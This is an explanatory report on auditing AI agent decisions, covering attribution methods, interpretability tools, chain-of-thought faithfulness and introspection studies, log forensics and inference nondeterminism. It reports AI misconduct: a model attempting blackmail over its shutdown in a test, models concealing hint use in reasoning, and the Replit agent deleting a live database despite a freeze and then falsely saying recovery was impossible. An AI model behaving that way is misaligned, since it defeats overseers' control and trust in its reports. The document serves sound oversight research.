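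Two later benchmarks include such intermediate steps. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, assembled more than 1,300 agent sessions covering ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals. In each session, annotators marked one component as the root cause. For some unsafe actions, they also marked the chain of components linking it to the action. A language model helped with the annotation, and people reviewed the results.

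In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) object to naming a single root cause, because different parts of an action can have different sources. When an agent cancels a flight, the decision may rest on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's request. Their benchmark therefore attaches a question to each action, such as which policy governed it or where a parameter came from. It has 1,396 questions.

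The method runs small open-weight models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on the recorded session and doesn't use the acting model. For each small model, software compares the recorded action with an alternative that lacks the element in question, and computes how sensitive the choice between them is to each token. This takes two ordinary passes through the model and one backward pass, which covers all tokens at once. The software then raises the scores of tokens related to the question. On the same small models, ContextCite needed 64 passes and one-at-a-time deletion needed about 41. The new method took two to three seconds per question, compared with 10 to 16 for ContextCite. An earlier method, AttriBoT, also uses small models to save money, but it uses them to approximate the results of removal tests on the large model.

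The system combined three small models and used another language model to choose when they disagreed. It found the annotated source for 64.5 per cent of 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 60.4 per cent right just by reading the session and the question.

These scores measure agreement with annotations that GPT-5.6 drafted and people checked. In a further test on sessions from open-weight models, some of the small models ranked the sources better than the acting model did, so the annotations probably record what a careful reader would take to be the basis of the action, rather than what the acting model used. Liu and colleagues state that their traces don't establish causes inside the acting model.

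### Resampling the reasoning

If an agent wrote out its reasoning before it acted, a reviewer can test how individual sentences affected the output. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and *Thought Branches* (2025) do this by resampling. The researchers keep the reasoning before a given sentence, discard the rest, and have the model continue from that point many times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means much the same as the original, and others begin with a different one. They then compare the final answers from the two groups.

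The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 90 per cent of continuations that keep the original sentence and asks first in the other 10 per cent. With a different sentence, it deletes in 40 per cent and asks in 60 per cent. The importance of the sentence is

0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.75

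The figure doesn't show whether the sentence made deletion more or less likely, so the reviewer still needs the percentages. *Thought Anchors* concludes that the most important sentences tend to organise the reasoning rather than carry out a calculation step. It also reports a similar pattern in a second, smaller model, using 100 continuations and 20 solutions, half of them incorrect.

Removing a sentence may not remove the idea, because models often write the same thing again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* points out that this makes the sentence look unimportant even when the model relies on its content. The paper proposes a stricter measure that counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

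Written reasoning can also distort a removal test on the context. Suppose the agent had written, "The index lists a signed lease, but the manager wants everything old gone." If the reviewer deletes the index entry but leaves this sentence in place, the model still has the fact, and the entry may look unused. To measure the entry's full effect, the reviewer has to delete it and have the model rewrite everything that followed. If the agent read the entry at step 5 of a long task, that can mean rerunning 37 steps, with tools that respond as they did the first time.

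### Looking inside the model

Activation patching applies the same logic to the vectors inside the model. The researcher runs the model on two versions of the context, for example one with the index entry and one with a harmless entry of the same length in its place. The researcher then repeats the second run, but replaces the vectors at one layer and one position with those saved from the first run. If the probability of the command moves towards its value in the first run, the information about the lease passed through that layer and position.

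Researchers can also test single attention heads this way. Some heads specialise in retrieval. When a model repeats something from its input, these heads put their attention weight on the token it is about to copy. Switching off such a head and recomputing the output gives much better evidence than reading its attention weights, because it shows whether the output depended on what the head retrieved.

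*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines what a model has available for reasoning at a given moment. It draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared store that many brain processes can read. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026), contrasts a deliberate plan, which a person can describe, with adjusting one's posture without noticing. The study takes no position on whether models have experiences.

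Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to a vector in the middle of the model alters what the model will say, at that point and later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer. Applying the matrix to a vector gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A vector's J-space component is the part made up of a few such token directions.

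Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt whose answer was the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" scored highly in the model's middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

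A small group of attention heads spreads this content from one token to later ones. In one experiment, the researchers injected a concept into the model's vectors and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Switching off 1 per cent of the heads in the middle layers lowered the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower it.

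### What the model has read but is not holding

The J-space has a small capacity. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 token directions were active above chance, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the vectors. The number of separate ideas is smaller. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked in the top 25 at any point across the middle layers combined, and only one or two did in any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as the model read new ones.

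The results were different for lists from a single category. After the model had read the first few animals, nearly all the animals in the list were present, including those it hadn't read yet, because the directions together represented the category. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

An agent that reads an index at step 5 is therefore unlikely to still be holding the index's line about the lease in this way at step 42. Attention can still retrieve earlier representations of the line while they remain available, but only if something at step 42 prompts the retrieval. Gurnee and colleagues note that human working memory has no comparable store of earlier representations.

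The task strongly affects what the model retrieves. In one experiment, a model read the same passage after one of two questions. When it was asked to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When it was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions while it read the passage. Similarly, a request to free up disk space may give a model little reason to retrieve information about a lease, though this is an extrapolation from experiments with short prompts.

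A fact can also influence an output without entering the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. So the entry may still have had some effect even if "lease" is missing from the lens when the agent issues the command.

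Finding a fact in the lens is more informative, particularly when the output doesn't mention it. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic. It left them out of its reply and reported invented research progress instead. A reviewer with only the transcript might conclude that the model hadn't used the results. But the lens gave high scores to "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests it noticed them and judged them false.

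A word's appearance in the lens doesn't prove that it influenced the output either, so the researchers also tested what happened when they suppressed such words. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovered compromising information about an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13. Recognizing that the scenario was artificial had therefore helped keep the model from attempting blackmail, though it still declined in most runs after the suppression.

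The lens covers only concepts that have a single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its output. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so someone who saw "lease", "folder" and "delete" in a readout couldn't tell whether the model had understood that the folder contained the lease. The main results also come from a company studying its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model, which is much narrower than checking the capacity figures.

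### What a reviewer needs

All these methods start from the exact decision context, but they need very different access to the model.

| Method | Access to the acting model | Work for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Internal weights of each head | One run |
| Deleting one passage | Probability of a supplied output | Two runs |
| ContextCite | Probability of a supplied output | 32 runs or more |
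| Resampling the reasoning | The reasoning trace, and the ability to continue from part of it | Many continuations per sentence |
| Activation patching | Ability to read and change internal vectors | Two runs, plus one for each place tested |
| Jacobian lens | Ability to read internal vectors | One run, after a matrix is computed for each layer |
| Small substitute models | None | Two forward passes and one backward pass per substitute |

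A developer can do all of this with its own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can do it with open-weight models. A firm that uses a model only through a commercial service usually can't see the model's internal vectors, and may not be able to get the probability the model assigns to a command the firm supplies. If it can't, it has to run the model repeatedly on the same input and count how often the command appears, since the output can differ between runs.

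Counting works for large effects, but small ones take many more runs. About ten runs of each version would usually be enough to tell a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.30. Telling 0.95 from 0.94 would take about 8,000 runs of each, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the context includes an encrypted summary, the reviewer can't remove one fact from it and leave the rest. If the server evicted part of the KV cache, a rerun on the exact text won't reproduce what the model was working from.

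Once a provider retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run these tests on it. A newer model from the same developer is a poor replacement because versions can handle long inputs very differently. Substitute models like those of Liu and colleagues can still identify passages that a person should read, but they can't show which ones affected the original model's output. A reviewer can still use the saved context to establish that a fact was never supplied or that compaction removed it, because neither finding requires running the model. If the index entry was in the context when the agent deleted the folder, and nobody ran a removal test while the model was available, the reviewer may never be able to tell whether the model didn't use the entry or gave other information more weight.

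## What a model's own account of a past decision is worth

When a reviewer asks an agent why it deleted a folder, the agent usually gives a fluent explanation in the first person. This explanation is a new output, which the model produces from its weights and whatever text it has when the reviewer asks. That text now includes the question, and often the news that the folder held the only copy of a lease. How much the explanation can reveal about the earlier decision depends on what else remains in that text.

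### What the model can draw on

In an unbroken session, the model's input still includes the text from the time of the decision. In a transformer that writes from left to right, later text doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so attention can still read the internal states behind the command to delete. These states can contain information that was never put into words, which someone with only a transcript can't see. But the model still has to retrieve the relevant states and turn them into a correct explanation. It could instead give one that only sounds plausible, because it has learned what such explanations sound like from a great deal of human writing.

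A session can also be less complete than it looks, since the harness may have cleared the tool result that mattered. Anthropic's service drops some older Claude models' past reasoning when a new message arrives, so asking one of these models to explain a decision may delete the reasoning the reviewer is asking about.

After compaction, the model has a summary instead of the context in which it made the decision. If the summary records only that the agent deleted "old scans" to free up space, the model can elaborate on that, but so could any other reader. In the reported case behind the inbox experiment, the agent later told its user that it remembered her rule, but that doesn't show the rule was in its input when it deleted her emails.

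In a new session, someone usually pastes in the transcript and asks what went wrong. The model computes new internal states as it reads, so it is again interpreting a record, much as an outsider would. The transcript may include text that the harness had removed before the decision, or lack notices that the harness had inserted. But if a reviewer gives the same model the exact context of the decision, token for token, this amounts to resuming the original session, because each call is stateless. The only differences are small numerical ones and any cache entries that the server had evicted.

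### Whether written reasoning gives the real grounds

A reasoning trace is better evidence than a later explanation, because the model wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. It may also have helped to produce the action. But it may still omit considerations that affected the decision.

Researchers test this by planting one of those considerations themselves. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The six types of hint ranged from an expert's supposed opinion to an answer key that someone had obtained without permission. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of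 these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long, careful-looking reasoning isn't a sign of candour. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and recorded 10,276 switched answers. The share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its figure in the earlier test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were blunter, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that his standard for acknowledgement was broader.

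The scoring method also makes a large difference. The table shows the percentage of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint, under two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, any telling keyword counted as an acknowledgement, and three other models judged the traces without one.

| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
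|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata tags list it as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but by the stricter judgement only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A trace can therefore mention a consideration and still misrepresent how much it counted. The first row is a concern for anyone reviewing agents, because agents constantly read their own earlier plans and replies and might follow one without citing it.

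A keyword search also found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a reply to a multiple-choice question doesn't have to explain anything. Either way, a reviewer who has only the agent's final message would usually miss the hint's influence.

### When an influence leaves no trace

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested an explanation for these omissions on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything, because attention can carry the hinted answer straight to the output. If the model has to solve a sum to get the hinted answer, it generally needs to write out the working, so the hint appears in the trace.

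Dhoot and colleagues gave each model questions it could already answer correctly, with hints pointing to a wrong answer. They measured how often the model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints and 5 with complex ones. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 3 points even with simple hints. Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints, but its reasoning almost always showed that it had. The researchers acknowledge that some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't solve them, or because explicit reasoning made them less inclined to follow a hint.

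A trace is therefore probably a better guide to a calculation than to a simple influence. In the lease case, the manager's order to clear old files and the index entry are both simple influences, so either could have affected the command without appearing in the reasoning.

Training affects what models leave out. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple-hint test on successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model followed the hint 19 per cent of the time. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the planted answer was different, and wrote that it would go with the planted one. After the next stage, it followed the hint 15 per cent of the time but concealed this more often (57 per cent of the time, up from 43). In these cases it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present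 it as its own, which would give a reader no reason to doubt the trace.

What a model's reasoning records also depends on where the information came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as political leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When the answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

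Asking the models to say where information came from narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in only seven of them, sometimes by making the reasoning less open about the user's message. Political leanings are very different from a line about a lease, but an agent gets most of its information from tools, so tests that put the hint in the user's message may overstate how often agents acknowledge a hint.

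*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues much more often than models without that training. Even so, omissions from a trace are hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a passage influenced the action, and assumes that the reasoning never cites a passage that had no influence. If the model acknowledges real influences 25 per cent of the time, an omission lowers that chance only to 43 per cent. If it acknowledges them 90 per cent of the time, an omission lowers the chance to 9 per cent. The reviewer rarely knows which figure applies to the model and task.

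A mention is more informative. If the agent wrote "the index lists a signed lease" before it deleted the folder, it had evidently noticed the entry, though the entry may still have had little effect on the command.

Reviewers often can't read a model's full reasoning. Several providers return only a summary, so a consideration missing from the summary may have been in the original. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) examined sample records in the formats of six agent platforms and tools. The agent's action was recoverable from all six, but the model's reasoning wasn't recoverable from any. The paper used one constructed example per format, so records from real deployments may contain more.

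### Access to earlier internal states

An account given in the same session could still be better than an outsider's if the model can read its own earlier states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in 2025 that tested this by changing those states and asking the model about them.

In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models", Jack Lindsey tested whether a model could detect a concept that had been added to its activations. He recorded the model's activations as it read "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that concept. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The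 model passed only if it reported an injection before naming the concept and then named it correctly. If it had named the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. Across 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models that Lindsey tested reported one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

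Opus 4.1 did much worse without the explanation about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. A reviewer's question about a failed task is more like that open question, because it doesn't tell the model which internal state to look for.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a review of a past decision. The model read a sentence and was supposed to reply with the first word that came to mind, but the researcher wrote the reply for it, for example "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with the vector for "bread" added while the model read the sentence, before the planted reply. This time the model more often accepted that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes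 invented a reason for having thought of it.

The visible text was identical in both versions, so the change in the model's answer must have come from the altered internal states. A vector for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did the "bread" vector when Lindsey added it only after the planted reply, while the model read his question. This is good evidence that a model can use earlier internal states when it judges whether an output was its own. It also shows that the judgement can be wrong, because the model claimed to have intended a word it hadn't produced.

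*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen-32B, an open-weight model. The researchers injected the concept only while the model built the KV cache for the first turn. The model's later output probabilities still showed signs of the injection. It could have reached them only through the stored keys and values, which the model no longer uses after compaction.

### How specific that access is

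Noticing that something is unusual is much easier than explaining it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent replies at its best layer, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8 per cent of cases. At one setting, the injections also led Qwen to say 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

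*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) relays an argument that detecting an injected vector is nevertheless meaningful, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of tampering. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that the model may only be registering that its state is odd. They added trials that used an unusual prompt, rather than an injected vector, to push the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported injections in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish injections from unusual prompts. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because only Anthropic has access to their internals.

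Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. The apparent self-knowledge was something an outsider could have worked out from the same text.

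Models can know their general tendencies more reliably than they know how they made a particular decision. Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained two OpenAI models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their choices. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have stored this knowledge during training and may not observe themselves as they decide. An agent could therefore be right that it usually prioritizes a manager's orders, but its statement wouldn't establish that it did so at step 42.

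None of these experiments tested whether a model could identify which passage in a long session had caused an action. They provide evidence that models have some access to their earlier internal states while those states remain available, but the access is unreliable and often not specific enough to show whether a fact was unused or outweighed by other considerations.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which runs an online platform for creating software. He had ordered a freeze on code changes, but the agent deleted his live database. When he questioned it, the agent gave reasons for the deletion and information about recovering the data.

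Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it "made a catastrophic error in judgment", "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". According to SFist (2025), it also wrote, in replies that Lemkin screenshotted, that it had disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Both statements were false. Lemkin wrote soon afterwards that the rollback had worked. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

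The agent was right that it had deleted production data, as Masad confirmed in a post. But there is no independent evidence that anything in the model corresponded to panic. People often blame their mistakes on panic, and a model trained on their writing can produce the same explanation whatever caused the deletion. An outsider with Lemkin's complaint and a list of the commands could have written nearly all of the confession.

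The agent's statement that it had disregarded Lemkin's directives is also weaker evidence than it seems. It suggests that the agent had the directives in its decision context and either did not use them or gave more weight to something else. But the agent might have written the same thing if the directives had dropped out of its context before the deletion and returned when Lemkin complained. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the decision context. Solozobov's reconstruction of the case from public sources recovers the command but no reasoning.

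Recovering the data can make a review harder. The rollback feature covers code edits, database changes and "AI conversation context", according to a description quoted in The Stack. If a rollback also rewinds the conversation, it removes the one session in which the model might still have had access to its earlier states. A reviewer should save a copy of the session before the rollback.

Replit's repairs didn't depend on the agent's explanation. Fortune reports that they included separating development databases from production ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases protects the data whether the agent lacked an instruction, had it but didn't use it, or gave something else more weight.

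### Turning an account into a test

A model's account is most useful for choosing what to test, because testing every sentence of a long decision context takes a lot of work. If the agent in the lease case writes that it followed the manager's order and overlooked the index, the reviewer can start with the passages about the order and the index.

The reviewer should first check whether the index entry was in the decision context. If it wasn't, the agent can't have overlooked it, however convincing its explanation is. If it was, the reviewer can check the claim of an oversight with removal tests on the order and the entry. The agent's account may also mention something that nobody suspected, such as a line in a project file about disposing of scans. The reviewer can test that in the same way.

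It is best for the reviewer to put the question to a copy of the saved session, in neutral terms and before telling the model what the folder contained. Asking several separate copies can reveal that the explanation varies between runs. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, since the same model can make the same mistake every time. For example, Qwen's wrong guesses were mostly "apple".

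People should check a model's claims about the outside world before acting on them. If Lemkin had believed the model's claim that a rollback was impossible, he might have abandoned data that he could still recover. A model's statements about its motives shouldn't determine who is at fault unless a replay or other evidence supports them. Its promise not to repeat a mistake doesn't change its weights, and the promise is lost when the session ends unless someone writes the rule into a file that the harness loads next time.

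## What logs and records let a reviewer reconstruct

A reviewer needs the decision context to test whether an agent used a fact, or to question a copy of its session. Agents leave many records, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) counts everything from prompts and tool outputs to timestamps and error codes as logs. But the harness assembles the model's input afresh for each call, and if it doesn't save the assembled text, the reviewer has to rebuild it from whatever pieces remain.

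*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines how much a reviewer can reconstruct from the records of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Users message it through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can send emails, control a browser, manage a calendar and change files. A language model, usually on a provider's servers, chooses the actions, and OpenClaw is the harness that carries them out. OpenClaw keeps its records on the user's disk.

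### How the OpenClaw study worked

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole disk they could copy. They first read the source code to learn where the program might save data. Then they carried out one action at a time, such as sending a voice message or having the agent start a sub-agent, and copied the disk after each. Software compared each copy with the one before and listed the files that were new, missing, or changed in name, content or timestamp. The researchers filtered out changes that the operating system makes on its own, opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had sent.

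Gruber and Hilgert knew exactly what they had done between two copies, so they could work out what each trace meant. An investigator can use the resulting catalogue on a computer whose history nobody knows. They sort the traces into five groups.

| Group | Traces in OpenClaw | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text saved with the model's replies | Only what the provider returns, often a summary |
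| Identity and configuration | Settings, earlier copies of the settings, files that define the agent's role and limits | No lasting copy of the tool descriptions the model received |
| Knowledge | Memory files, a profile of the user, a search index over the memory | Edits that people made outside the agent |
| Communication | Messages, attachments, channel settings | The saved text includes material the user may never have seen |
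| Actions | Commands and results, scheduled tasks, sub-agent runs | Some sub-agent entries disappear after an hour by default |

They also checked the groups against published lists of traces from two other systems, Microsoft's AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app. All the AI-specific traces fitted the groups. The AutoGen list had no reasoning or action traces, partly because AutoGen had phased out its runtime logging and partly because the earlier investigators hadn't looked for such records.

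The session transcript is the richest single source, with evidence from all five groups. A shared identifier links each command to its result, so a reviewer can trace a deletion back through the model's reasoning to the message that prompted it. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the file may still be on the disk.

When the main agent delegates work, its task description appears in the sub-agent's transcript under the label "user". A reviewer who reads only that transcript could blame a person for an instruction that the main agent wrote.

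### What OpenClaw does not keep

OpenClaw doesn't store the context it assembles for each call. Gruber and Hilgert treat this as a basic limit on any reconstruction, because the memory and settings on disk may have changed between the incident and the examination.

Some useful records are short-lived. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old, and users can't change that limit in the settings. These logs can list the tools available to the model in a particular run, information the transcript lacks. Someone who restarts the agent the next day to ask what happened may therefore destroy evidence.

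OpenClaw sometimes saves a report of which files it inserted into the system prompt and how many characters came from each. Gruber and Hilgert found that this report may be missing, or may describe only the latest state rather than the state at the call under review. Even a complete report would give a file's name and length but not its wording at the time.

When the agent reads or edits a file with its tools, the transcript contains the operation and its content, so a reviewer can often recover the file's earlier wording there. But a user can change the same file in a text editor, which leaves nothing in the transcript. If the property manager had added "old scans may go" to the agent's instruction file and removed the line after the deletion, the transcript might not show either edit.

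When OpenClaw compacts the context by summarising it, it adds an entry to the transcript at that point, so a reviewer can at least tell that the model no longer had all the earlier text in its original form.

Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and they examined only the disk, not the computer's working memory or network traffic. When OpenClaw calls an outside provider, it sends the full text of the call, so the provider may have the only exact copy, for as long as it keeps one.

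### Rebuilding the context at one step

Gruber and Hilgert see a need for clear guidance on reconstructing context. The following procedure draws on their findings and on how harnesses clear and compact text.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the disk before anyone restarts the agent, lets it continue or rolls anything back. Ask the model's provider to keep any copies of the calls.
2. **Find the output.** Locate the command in the transcript and set aside everything that came after it. In the lease case, this includes the manager's complaint and anything the agent wrote in reply.
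3. **Establish the versions.** Identify the model, the harness, the system prompt and the tool descriptions in force. OpenClaw's transcript has an entry for each change of model during a session. Its old settings files have dates, so the latest one from before the incident gives an approximate configuration, and the source code for that version of the harness should contain its standard tool descriptions.
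4. **Start from the last summary.** Find the most recent compaction before the command. Begin with its summary and any recent turns that the harness kept word for word.
5. **Add the later messages.** Put back the user's messages, the model's replies, the commands and their results, in order. Include earlier reasoning only if the service kept it in the input for that model.
6. **Take out cleared results.** Apply the harness's own rules for old tool results and put its placeholders where the results used to be.
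7. **Restore the memory files.** Use the wording from the moment the harness loaded each file, which may be the start of the session. Work backwards through the agent's edits, and check backups and the drive's version history for edits by people.
8. **Mark what is uncertain.** Label each part as recorded, inferred or unknown. If a gap could affect the decision, build one version for each plausible way to fill it.

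The sixth and seventh steps are the easiest to get wrong, because the transcript and the current files look complete. A reviewer who skips the sixth step may conclude from the rebuilt context that the agent had the index entry and didn't use it, when the harness had cleared it.

### Checking the result against token counts

OpenClaw's transcripts record token counts for each model reply. Gruber and Hilgert mention these counts as a way to measure how much an agent used its model. The counts could also help a reviewer check a rebuilt context, though this is an inference from the transcript's fields and not an established forensic method.

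The reviewer counts the tokens in the rebuilt text with the tokenizer of the model that acted, then compares the total with the input tokens recorded for that call. Suppose the record shows 45,000 input tokens for the call that made the deletion, but the rebuilt text has 51,900, which is 6,900 more. If the session contains two old tool results of 3,500 tokens each, one of which might be the index file, and the harness replaces each cleared result with a 50-token placeholder, clearing both would remove exactly 6,900 tokens.

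Comparing consecutive calls is often easier, because the system prompt and tool descriptions add the same number of tokens to each. If one call had 41,000 input tokens, and the reply and tool result that followed came to 4,000, the next call should have about 45,000. A sudden drop shows when content was removed. In the token budget worked out earlier, the input falls from 179,000 tokens at step 42 to 17,000 at step 43, and a reviewer could find the compaction from those two numbers even if the harness hadn't logged it.

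The check is better at ruling things out than at confirming them. If the index file had 3,500 tokens and the recorded total leaves room for only 300 beyond the text already accounted for, the model can't have received the whole file. A matching total is weaker evidence because two errors can cancel out. Several old results may also be about the same length, so a reviewer can't always tell from the total which one the harness cleared. A memory file that contained "keep old scans" in March and "delete old scans" in April would have almost the same length in both months.

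The reviewer also has to know what the recorded token count covers. Some services list tokens read from a cache separately, though they are still part of the input. Other totals combine several calls, which may explain why Anthropic's developer kit can overcount after a web search.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even rerunning the model on a perfect copy of the decision context may not reproduce the decision, mainly because the software usually samples each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

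Rerunning a model on the same input often doesn't reproduce its original output, even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

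A user who sends the same request to a language model twice can get slightly different probabilities each time, because servers process requests from different users together in batches. The most efficient way to split up a long sum depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Splitting the sum differently changes the order of addition, which can slightly change the result. For ordinary use of a language model, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that results vary because the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order. It points out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives identical results down to the last bit.

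When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then depends on a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different outputs. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a blog post about the experiment. The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. After that change, all 1,000 outputs matched, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte.

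Besides batching, such differences can also come from a server reusing stored computation for the start of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending every request alone, so that other users' requests couldn't interfere. Even then, reuse changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. The paper also cites an earlier study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. A reviewer who reruns an open-weight model on different software from the original may therefore be testing a somewhat different system.

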